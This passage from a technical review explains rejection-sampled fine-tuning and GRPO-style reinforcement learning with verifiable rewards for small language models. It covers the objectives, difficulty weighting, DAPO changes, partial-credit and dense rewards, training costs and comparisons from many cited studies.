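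ReST-EM improved the large version of Google's PaLM 2 by 6.3 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 6.4 points on APPS, a set of programming problems. Smaller versions gained 5.9 points on MATH and 5.6 on APPS. Larger models therefore don't always gain less, despite the LLaMA results. Before training, the large PaLM 2 solved only 44 percent of the MATH test problems even by majority vote over 64 samples, so it had a lot of room to improve, whereas LLaMA 33B could already solve most of its training problems.

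Singh and colleagues also compared the model's own solutions with human-written ones, using one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH questions. The model's own solutions made better training data. They suggest this is because such solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway.

### What the method optimises

SFT raises the probability of its target texts. When those targets are the model's own correct answers, the effect on the pass rate is less obvious.

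Let p be the probability that the model's next completion for a problem is correct. It is the sum of P(y), the probability of completion y, over all correct completions. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the change in a quantity for a small change in each parameter. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient of p is

∇p = Σ P(y) ∇log P(y), summed over correct completions y

This is an average over the model's own samples in which every wrong completion counts as zero. A developer who draws N samples, with scores r₁ … r_N of 1 or 0, can therefore estimate it as

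∇p ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇log P(yᵢ)

SFT on every accepted completion follows the same sum without the factor 1/N. That factor is the same for every problem, so removing it doesn't change the sum's direction, and the first training step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average pass rate fastest. Later steps only approximate the direction of fastest increase, because the model has changed but the training set has not.

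If each solved problem gets the same total weight, however many correct completions it has, the sum is divided by K, the number of correct completions, instead of N. With many samples, K/N is close to p, so the result is close to ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) also finds that rejection sampling optimises something close to the logarithm of the success probability. *RL2ML* (2026) describes the difference between the two objectives by how they weight each problem's ∇p. The weight is 1 for the average pass rate and 1/p for the average of log p.

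The same gain in pass rate counts differently under the two goals. Raising one pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the average as much as raising another from 0.90 to 0.91. But the first change increases the natural logarithm of the pass rate by 0.69, and the second increases it by 0.011.

With a limited number of samples, equal weighting only partly reaches the logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its average effect is the sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@N, with weights 1, 1/2 and so on down to 1/N. This simplifies to

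∇p × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p

The chance of at least one correct completion is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *ANCORA* (2026) also identifies this as the factor separating this estimate from ∇log p. At p = 0.05, ∇log p would give a weight of 20. With eight samples the weight is only 6.7, because about two-thirds of the time none of them is correct.

Singh and colleagues arrive at the logarithm differently, through expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the text that led to an answer known to be correct. The first step holds the model fixed, samples texts from it and keeps those with correct answers. The second step fits the model to those texts. The two steps then repeat.

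The method comes with a guarantee. The ratio of the new pass rate to the old one equals the average of P_new(y)/P_old(y) over the old model's correct completions. Because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms,

log p_new − log p_old ≥ average of (log P_new(y) − log P_old(y))

If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the correct completions to a problem by 0.1 on average, the pass rate on that problem must grow by a factor of at least e^0.1, a relative increase of about 10.5 percent. This guarantee assumes that the verifier makes no errors and that the samples represent all the ways the model gets the problem right. It covers only the training problems, so performance on new ones must be tested separately.

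### Why easy problems dominate, and what a cap changes

Suppose a developer draws 192 samples for each of four problems. The table gives the average number of training examples each problem supplies, assuming the verifier is perfect and duplicates are kept.

| Pass rate | Keep every correct answer | Keep at most 10 | Keep at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 172.8 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
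| 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a cap on solutions per problem, the easiest problem supplies about 95 percent of the examples, though the model has the least to learn from it. A cap of 10 makes the two easier problems contribute almost equally, which brings training close to the logarithmic goal. Singh and colleagues capped both their datasets at 10 for this reason.

Easy problems influence the model less than their number of examples suggests. As a simple illustration, suppose each problem's pass rate p depends on one adjustable number z through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Keeping every correct answer pushes z upward in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the problem with a pass rate of 0.9 and 0.048 for the one at 0.05. The easy problem's push is only about twice as large, even though it has 18 times as many examples. With equal weights, the push is proportional to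 1 − p, which is 0.1 for the easy problem and 0.95 for the hard one, so the hard problem's push is almost ten times as large.

Caps also raise the share of wrong answers in the training set. Suppose the verifier accepts 5 percent of wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of right ones. Half of the answers it accepts for the problem with a pass rate of 0.05 are then wrong, compared with fewer than 1 percent for the problem with a pass rate of 0.9. If the developer keeps every accepted answer from these two problems, about 5 percent of the training set is wrong. With a cap of 10 answers per problem, about 25 percent is wrong. A cap therefore works best with a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers.

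A problem that the model never solves adds no term to the sum, so no cap or weighting can give it any effect on training. More sampling can help only if the pass rate is above zero, and even then it may not. At a pass rate of 0.001, 192 samples contain no correct answer 83 percent of the time. Training on related problems can still make such a problem solvable. Without hints, Zelikman and colleagues' model generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add numbers one digit shorter.

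Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on MATH questions that the original model answered correctly between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Easier questions left less room for improvement, and the model produced fewer correct solutions to harder ones.

### Geometry: a gain that varies between runs

Yue and Qu (2026) applied RFT to Qwen2.5-7B in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*. Each prompt contained a geometry problem and a list of the facts given in its text or diagram. The model wrote a derivation that ended in a number, and a program compared that number with the stored answer.

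With greedy decoding, the original model solved 51.8 percent of 386 easy and medium test problems. RFT on all the accepted answers that were complete and of suitable length raised this to 60.1 percent in one run but only 55.7 percent in a repeat with another random seed, gains of 8.3 and 3.9 points. On 184 hard problems, RFT with a more targeted choice of examples scored 42.9 percent in one run and 37.0 percent in the next. Some of this spread comes from measurement, since the same trained model's score could change by about three points depending on how the software grouped the test problems.

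Selecting solutions for variety gave steadier results. Yue and Qu kept up to four solutions per hard problem, spread across different lengths and sources, and two per easier problem. They chose partly by scores from a separately trained model, which left 4,901 solutions to 2,556 problems. Over three training seeds, greedy accuracy averaged 57.3 percent on the easier test problems and 39.0 percent on the hard ones. Pass@16 on the easier problems rose only from 89.9 to 90.4 percent, so the model had mostly become more reliable at problems it could already solve within 16 attempts.

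The correct answers seldom came with sound derivations. Yue and Qu sampled the variety-trained model on a harder set and had GPT-5.4 judge one derivation that reached the correct answer for each of 195 problems, without telling it which answers were right. It found only 12 supported by the given facts. It may have been too strict in places, since about 12 percent of its rejections involved details the text left open, but human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. Nobody ran the same audit on the original model, so RFT may not have caused the poor reasoning.

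### Reranking: no gain when luck often passes the check

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested RFT on video recommendation in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*. The model received a user's viewing history and a list of candidate videos, all written as short codes. It had to write out its reasoning and rank the ten best candidates. Exactly one candidate was a video the user had liked, shared or watched at length.

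They started from models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters that had already learned the task from a larger model's examples. For each of 6,000 prompts, they sampled eight responses and kept the first valid one that ranked the correct video highest. About a third of the prompts produced an example, 1,940 for the 1.7B model and 1,912 for the 8B model. Keeping at most one response per prompt gave all solved prompts equal weight.

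The test used 400 other users and a score called NDCG@5, which is 1 if the right video comes first, falls to 0.39 for fifth place and is 0 below that. RFT changed the smaller model's average from 0.225 to 0.223, well within the margin of error. The larger model's average fell from 0.237 to 0.211, and the 95 percent interval for the change was −0.047 to −0.005. That interval accounts for the choice of test users but not for variation between training runs. The larger model had improved on the development data used to choose the checkpoint.

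Luck may explain much of the failure. The table compares the share of prompts that produced an accepted response with the share expected from eight independent random rankings.

| Candidates in the list | 1.7B model | 8B model | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.1% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| 20 | 41.2% | 39.1% | 33.7% |
| 30 | 33.6% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 22.9% | 23.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 12.8% | 14.1% | 7.7% |

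With ten candidates, the models did about as well as chance. They did better than chance on longer lists, but many of the accepted responses could also have been lucky. Imitating a lucky ranking teaches the model little about what the user likes. Zelikman and colleagues described this danger for tasks where guessing works. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A developer can compare a model's results with chance before training, using very little computation.

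### Learning from attempts that failed

RFT discards every failed attempt, even one with a single mistake near the end. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead build training texts that contain wrong attempts, a prompt to reflect on them, and then a correct solution. They report consistently better results than RFT on mathematics, especially on hard problems that need long solutions.

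Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, filtered individual steps of programming trajectories, in which a model reads files, edits code and runs commands over many turns. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each step of the failed trajectories without knowing how they had ended. The student model still saw the steps labelled harmful as context but was not trained to reproduce them. In principle, the student can then learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

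The student in their experiment had 32 billion parameters, and another model had written the trajectories, so this is not a pure case of a small model learning from itself. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix reported faults in real software and its fixes are checked by running tests.

| Training data | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| none (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories, unfiltered | 28.5% |
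| 5,000 successful trajectories only (RFT) | 30.9% |
| both sets, without the harmful steps of the failed ones | 32.2% |
| both sets, without the harmful steps of either | 29.4% |

Filtering by step beat RFT by 1.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Retraining with another seed can shift the score by about 1.1 points, which is nearly as large as the advantage. In a separate comparison that used only failed trajectories and five training runs in total, removing the harmful steps raised the score from 28.5 to 29.7 percent.

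The labels were also unreliable. On 444 steps that Slinko and colleagues labelled by hand, Claude found only 28 percent of the harmful ones, and about 40 percent of the steps it called harmful were not harmful. These errors might explain why also filtering the successful trajectories made the result worse. Labelling the 5,000 failed trajectories cost $660.

Training only on failed trajectories, without any filtering, raised the model's score from 7.0 to 28.5 percent, only 2.4 points below the score from training on successful ones. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on whether the examples had passed the tests. It probably came from learning how to use the tools and work through a repair.

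## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Unlike rejection-sampled fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also learns from the completions that fail. It samples new completions after every update or every few updates, so the training text comes from a nearly current version of the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used RLVR algorithms, adds a few things to a simple formula.

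### From the policy gradient to GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model choosing tokens. The simple formula is the policy gradient. The developer samples G completions y₁ … y_G for a problem, gets a score rᵢ for each, and moves the parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇log P(yᵢ)

When correct completions score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, this is the same estimate of the pass rate's gradient, ∇p, that fine-tuning on correct completions is based on.

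The estimate is noisy. Suppose all eight completions for a problem are correct. The formula makes those eight more likely at the expense of all others, including correct ones that the sampling happened to miss. Subtracting a baseline b from every score usually reduces this noise:

(1/G) Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇log P(yᵢ)

If b is the group's average score, a group of eight correct completions causes no change to the model. In a mixed group, the wrong completions have a negative weight, so training makes them less likely.

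A baseline b does not change the average update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this token by token, and the same proof works for whole completions. The average of ∇log P(y) over the model's own samples is Σ P(y) ∇log P(y), which equals Σ ∇P(y). Because the probabilities always add up to 1, this sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero.

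Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with the mean score of the group. Each completion's own score is part of that mean, which multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G (seven eighths for a group of eight) but leaves its direction unchanged. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result is the advantage of completion i:

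Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

In the counting example, two of the eight completions were correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct completion has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Rarer outcomes get advantages that are larger in magnitude. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, and if only one were wrong, its advantage would be −2.65.

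Every token in a completion gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the halving shortcut as much as the sound solution, and it penalizes the good early steps of a failed attempt as much as the mistake that made it fail.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

Generating text takes a lot of time, so developers often make several updates from one batch of completions. After the first update, the batch comes from a slightly outdated model. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

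ρᵢₜ = P_new(token t of completion i) / P_old(token t of completion i)

P_old is the probability under the model that wrote the batch, and P_new is the probability under the model as it now is. For each problem, training maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ) − β Dᵢₜ ]

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in completion i, and clip keeps the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is usually 0.2. The last term is an optional penalty D with strength β.

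If a token in a correct completion starts with a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, no longer increases the objective. If the completion is wrong, lowering the probability below 0.4 has no further benefit. Because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, it still corrects a token that has moved the wrong way, such as one in a correct completion that has fallen to 0.3. With a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

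The penalty D discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen reference copy, usually the model before training. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With q = P_ref/P_new for a token,

D = q − log q − 1

D is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference copy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.6, D is about 0.016. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04 and took its scores from a learned reward model. The usual reason for the penalty is that a learned reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

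Liu and colleagues drop the penalty, arguing that rule-based verifiers remove this concern. Their argument assumes that the verifier is sound, but programs can have loopholes too. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference copy needs. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops it as well, because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

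### Groups without a signal

If all the completions in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. In rejection-sampled fine-tuning, a group with only wrong answers is also useless, but one with only correct answers still supplies training examples.

For a problem with pass rate p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

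At p = 0.05 this is about 34 percent, so two out of three groups are wasted.

The division by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. For scores of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)) when the group is large. Without the division, the average update is proportional to ∇p, so with it the average update is close to

∇p / √(p(1−p))

This is twice the gradient of arcsin(√p). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* likewise finds that GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√p), whereas plain policy gradients maximise p itself. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

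Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. In small groups it is much weaker than the formula implies, because most groups on very hard or very easy problems provide no training signal. If k is the share of correct answers in a group, the average weight on ∇p is the mean of √(k(1−k)) over all possible groups, divided by p(1−p). The table gives the results.

| Pass rate | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Weight on ∇p, very large groups | Average weight on ∇p, groups of eight |
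|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 10.1 | 2.6 |

With groups of eight answers, a problem with success rate p = 0.01 gets only about 1.4 times the weight of one with p = 0.5, compared with five times in very large groups. The training signal from the harder problem is also rare but large when it occurs, which makes training noisier.

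### Why wrong answers grow longer

The factor 1/|yᵢ| in the objective divides a completion's advantage evenly among its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token receives −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore favours long answers when they are wrong and short answers when they are correct, since each token in a short correct answer receives a larger share of the positive advantage.

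Liu and colleagues showed that answers grow longer during training partly because GRPO divides by each completion's length. Researchers had often read this growth as a sign that a model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which divides by a constant instead and leaves out the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both methods. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison does not show whether removing the standard deviation helps.

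*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both correct and incorrect completions led to longer outputs than training on only correct ones. Liu and colleagues found the same bias outside GRPO, in five public implementations of PPO that divide by length even though PPO's formula doesn't. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends switching to Dr. GRPO when answers get longer but accuracy does not improve.

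### The changes in DAPO

Yu and colleagues developed DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO, after plain GRPO gave disappointing results. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, which is too large to count as a small model, and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 32 attempts at each. The table shows their results as they added the changes one at a time.

| Change added | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
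| none (plain GRPO) | – | 30% |
| overlong filtering | ignores completions cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| clip-higher | raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| soft overlong punishment | lowers the reward gradually as a completion nears the limit | 41% |
| token-level loss | gives every token in the batch the same weight | 42% |
| dynamic sampling | replaces groups without a signal | 50% |

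Clip-higher counters a loss of variety in completions. The usual limit lets several updates on one batch multiply a token's probability by at most 1.2. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Likely wording can then become nearly certain while unlikely wording barely gains. In Yu and colleagues' first runs, the completions for some problems became almost identical. The token-level loss addresses the length problem that Liu and colleagues found.

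Dynamic sampling brought the largest improvement, at least when added last. It keeps generating groups until mixed ones fill the batch. At a pass rate of 0.05, this takes about three groups of eight for each one used, and at 0.01 about thirteen. Yu and colleagues report little effect on total training time, because a few very long completions take up most of the generation time. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a refined version that made training 53 percent more efficient than DAPO's original did.

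The benefit of dynamic sampling can disappear when the discarded text counts toward the token budget. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave each method the same budget of generated tokens. It covers 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and most of its main comparisons were fixed in writing before the runs. With small Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, dynamic sampling ended 1.8 points behind plain GRPO.

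Predicting which problems would be useful, before generating any answers, worked better. At each step, Singh and colleagues drew 24 problems and used the model's internal activations to estimate its chance of solving each one. They trained on the six problems with estimates closest to 50%, plus two random ones. Compared with plain GRPO using the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over more than 50 random seeds per model. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same problems.

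The selection method helped mainly when the model was likely to fail most of the candidate problems. This pattern held in five of six tests planned in advance. The method also sped up learning more than it raised final performance. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long, the method's lead over plain GRPO shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling the learning rate, the size of each update, improved plain GRPO on that model about as much as the method did. Developers should therefore tune the learning rate before adding a selection method.

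### Partial credit for a small search agent

A reward that separates completions more finely also leaves fewer groups without a signal. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model had to answer questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. It could write search queries, read five Wikipedia passages after each one, and search again before answering. The program scored only the final answer, and training left out the retrieved text because the model hadn't written it.

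They compared three rewards:

- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up, and 0 otherwise.
- **Token-F1** gives partial credit for shared words. It combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference (precision) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (recall), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
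- **Token-F1 with a floor** also gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference.

If the reference is "New York City", the answer "New York" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its token-F1 is 0.8, while its exact-match score is 0. Partial credit can also reward wrong answers. "New Jersey" gets a token-F1 of 0.4 because it shares the word "New" with the reference.

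Jayadas and colleagues trained the model on one dataset, MuSiQue, using GRPO with groups of five and three random seeds per reward. They tested on 51,713 questions from seven datasets, six of which were not used in training. Before training, the fraction of answers that exactly matched the reference averaged 0.092 across the datasets, with a prompt they had already optimised. The table gives the same measure after training. The single-seed columns use the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps, the longest span that all nine runs completed.

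| Reward in training | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Best run at any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token-F1 with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.322 |
| token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.352 |
| exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.318 |

All nine runs at least doubled the score, and the best nearly quadrupled it. In earlier work, researchers had found reinforcement learning alone too unstable for teaching models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters to search, and had relied on a larger teacher model. These runs used no teacher, although the model's maker had already trained it to follow instructions and call tools.

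The exact-match reward was the worst at every seed, even when the test was exact match. The evidence for this ranking is suggestive but weak. If the rewards made no difference, exact match would come last at all three seeds by chance one time in 27, and any one of the three rewards would do so one time in nine. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report scores, which can inflate the scores by different amounts. Only the gap at seed 44 is clearly larger than that effect. At that seed, the model trained with the exact-match reward rose from 0.249 to 0.318 by step 310 and overtook the one trained with token-F1 with a floor, so the exact-match reward may just be slow to start.

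Groups without a signal are a plausible cause. Early in training, just under 5 percent of trajectories matched exactly. If every question had that pass rate, only about a fifth of the groups of five would be mixed, and fewer would be if the successes were concentrated on easy questions. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how many groups were mixed, but the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients with every seed, which fits this explanation. Larger groups might therefore help as much as partial credit.

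The models trained on exact match failed mostly by not finishing. On questions that needed several facts, they ended 22.8 percent of trajectories without an answer, compared with 12.7 percent for token-F1 and 5.0 percent for token-F1 with a floor. Two searches was the most successful number under all three rewards, and among completed trajectories with two searches, the exact-match models were right slightly more often than the others. Under exact match, a wrong answer gets the same reward as no answer, so the model is rewarded for finishing only when its answer is exactly right. Partial credit rewards the model for finishing in more cases.

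It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. Jayadas and colleagues cite a 7-billion-parameter search model for which token-F1 also worked better, and a study of models with 3 billion parameters or more in which it did worse because the models stopped giving final answers until a penalty corrected this. Developers who use partial credit should still track exact matches separately. At seed 44, token-F1 with a floor produced the highest training reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training, because it rewarded well-formed wrong answers.

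### Credit for individual steps

Token-F1 takes almost no computation, but it still gives each trajectory a single score. Dense rewards, also called process rewards, give different steps of one completion different credit. They could stop GRPO from penalising the good steps in a failed solution, but estimating the value of a step usually takes extra computation.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the extra computation is worthwhile. To calculate their main dense reward, they cut each completion at five points and had the model write four new endings from each cut. The share of endings with a correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. Each segment's reward is the change in that chance between its start and its end. If the chance falls from 75 to 25 percent during a segment, its reward is −0.5, but earlier segments can still have positive rewards.

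The new endings made up 91 percent of all generated tokens, because each completion had twenty endings that averaged about half its length, or ten times its length in total. The table compares this dense reward with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| What both methods had in equal amounts | Accuracy of the dense reward relative to plain GRPO |
|---|---|
| updates | +1.5 points |
| training time | −7.8 points |
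| generated tokens | −14.3 points |

With equal tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates and the dense reward made 50. The dense reward's disadvantage is smaller when measured by training time, because the processor generates the endings in large batches and the model never trains on them. Generating one ending per cut instead of four reduced the dense reward's deficit to 2.2 points at equal time and 6.8 points at equal tokens.

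Estimates that need less compute came closer to plain GRPO but did not beat it at equal time either. A small regression on the model's activations can predict the chance of success without generating new endings. When Singh and colleagues used it as a baseline for each segment, accuracy was 0.7 points higher than with plain GRPO at equal tokens and 0.7 points lower at equal time. In a separate test, they trained with each of four dense rewards for as long as plain GRPO took to use up its token budget. All four scored below plain GRPO, the closest two by 1.1 points.

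These experiments used mathematics problems with solutions of at most 768 tokens, so they don't rule out a benefit from scoring steps on long tasks, where a single final score gives much less information about each step. In earlier reported results, VinePPO, which also scores steps by sampling new endings, outperformed GRPO. It used nine endings per reasoning step, and the models were already fine-tuned for the task. For short narrow tasks, the evidence favours scoring only the result and using the computation for more updates. The search study is compatible with this, since token-F1 also scores the result.

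### What a run costs

Reinforcement learning needs memory for both generating text and training, which used to require several data-centre processors. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to reduce this requirement, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two mid-range processors that rented for about $1 an hour each. Training and testing their best checkpoint cost $9, and all the experiments in the paper cost $526. The $9 covers only the last stage, since the starting model had already been trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The final model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7 before this training.

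In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 7.3 hours on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Renting the card at $0.645 an hour brought the total to $4.71. The card has 32 gibibytes of memory, but standard training of all the parameters would need 113 gibibytes for the weights and the optimiser. An AI agent that Chung and Du ran found two methods that together reduce the requirement to 18 gibibytes.

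The first method compresses each layer's gradient by keeping only the part that lies along 128 directions, chosen to fit the layer's current inputs. In a smaller model, this kept 45 percent of the gradient's squared norm, compared with 7 percent for random directions. The second method stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Rounding would normally erase the tiny updates of reinforcement learning, so four extra bits per weight carry the rounding error forward until it is large enough to change the stored weight. In a test on the smaller model, removing those four bits lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 69 to 61 percent.

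The 7B model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 43.0 percent on six mathematics tests. Six published models that other groups trained from the same starting point averaged 42.1 percent, at estimated costs of $54 to $1,077. Training all the parameters in the usual way with the same software gave 40.1 percent for $46.

Much of the apparent improvement over the untrained model may come from answering reliably in the expected format. Training raised sampled accuracy on MATH-500 from 30.2 to 79.9 percent, but the untrained model already reached 50.0 percent with greedy decoding, and 69.0 percent when Liu and colleagues also left out the usual prompt template.

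| Study | Parameters | Hardware | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Du | 7 billion | one RTX 5090 | $4.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | two L40S | $9, with testing |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | eight A100 | $112, as Chung and Du estimate |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8 billion | four RTX PRO 6000 | $120 to $140 |

The smallest model was the most expensive to train, but the runs also differed in hardware, software and length of text. At the start of training, a trajectory in one of the search runs took about 6,400 tokens, while the mathematics solutions in Chung and Du's runs took about 1,100. For a narrow task with short answers, a single run is now cheap enough to repeat with several seeds, and the variation between seeds in these studies is a good reason to do so.

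## The two methods compared on the same problems

RFT and GRPO can use the same problems and verifier. If GRPO does better, the cause could be that it uses failed completions, resamples constantly, or trains on more useful problems. The choice of problems greatly affects results even when the method stays the same.

### How many problems, and how hard

Bauer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on sets of 100, 200 or 500 problems. Besides the counting task, they generated graph problems, such as finding the largest set of nodes with no links between them, and spatial problems, such as giving one particle's position relative to another after a series of moves. Ten language models attempted every problem once. A problem counted as easy if at least two-thirds of them solved it and hard if no more than a third did. The mixed sets contained easy, medium and hard problems in about equal numbers.

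| Task and training set | Untrained | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

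Training on 100 mixed counting problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, which Bauer and colleagues describe as a fivefold gain in sample efficiency. Adding more mixed problems did not help. Within each task, training ran for the same number of steps regardless of set size, so each problem in a set of 500 came up a fifth as often as in a set of 100. Validation scores on the mixed counting problems were still rising when training stopped, so the larger sets may have needed longer runs.

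Training on the 100 easy counting problems made the model worse. Its average validation reward peaked at 0.89 at step 150 and fell to 0.59 by step 300, while the gradient at times grew to more than 850 times its usual size. Training on the 100 mixed problems caused no such collapse. Bauer and colleagues suggest that variety in difficulty can stabilise training on a small set.

On graph problems, the easy sets did better than the mixed sets at every size. The mixed sets contained larger graphs, which need longer answers, and the model often reached its limit of 2,048 tokens before it finished. During training, 67 to 73 percent of completions on mixed graphs contained no answer the program could read, compared with 59 to 65 percent on easy graphs.

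Bauer and colleagues ran each setting once, and the counting and spatial tests had 200 problems each. An accuracy near 44 percent therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so many of the differences in the table could be chance. For the three mixed counting sets, the paper also gives 50.0, 50.5 and 40.0 percent in its text but 44.2, 43.4 and 35.5 percent in its table. A share of 200 problems must be a multiple of half a percent, which is true of the figures in the text but not of most counting figures in the table, so the table may contain some other kind of average. Both versions put 100 mixed problems ahead of 500, but the exact tie with 500 easy problems appears only in the table.

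### The counting task with both methods

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares RFT and GRPO on the same counting problems, with the same verifier and limit on answer length. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Chaudhry classed a problem as easy if at least six of this model's eight completions were correct, and as hard if at most one was.

The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model had solved between one and seven times out of eight. GRPO learns only from problems with both right and wrong completions. If its advantage over RFT comes from ignoring the other problems, RFT should catch up when it trains on the curated set.

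For RFT, Chaudhry drew 192 completions per problem from the untrained model and fine-tuned on all the correct ones, apart from exact duplicates. GRPO ran for 300 steps with eight problems per step and eight completions per problem. Both methods therefore used 19,200 completions on the sets of 100 problems, but RFT had only 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tuned RFT with 27 trial runs but used a single recipe for GRPO, adapted from Bauer and colleagues, so the tuning favoured RFT. Chaudhry also wrote down the hypotheses and criteria for success before any training.

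The table gives greedy accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three seeds. The untrained model scored 67.3 percent.

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
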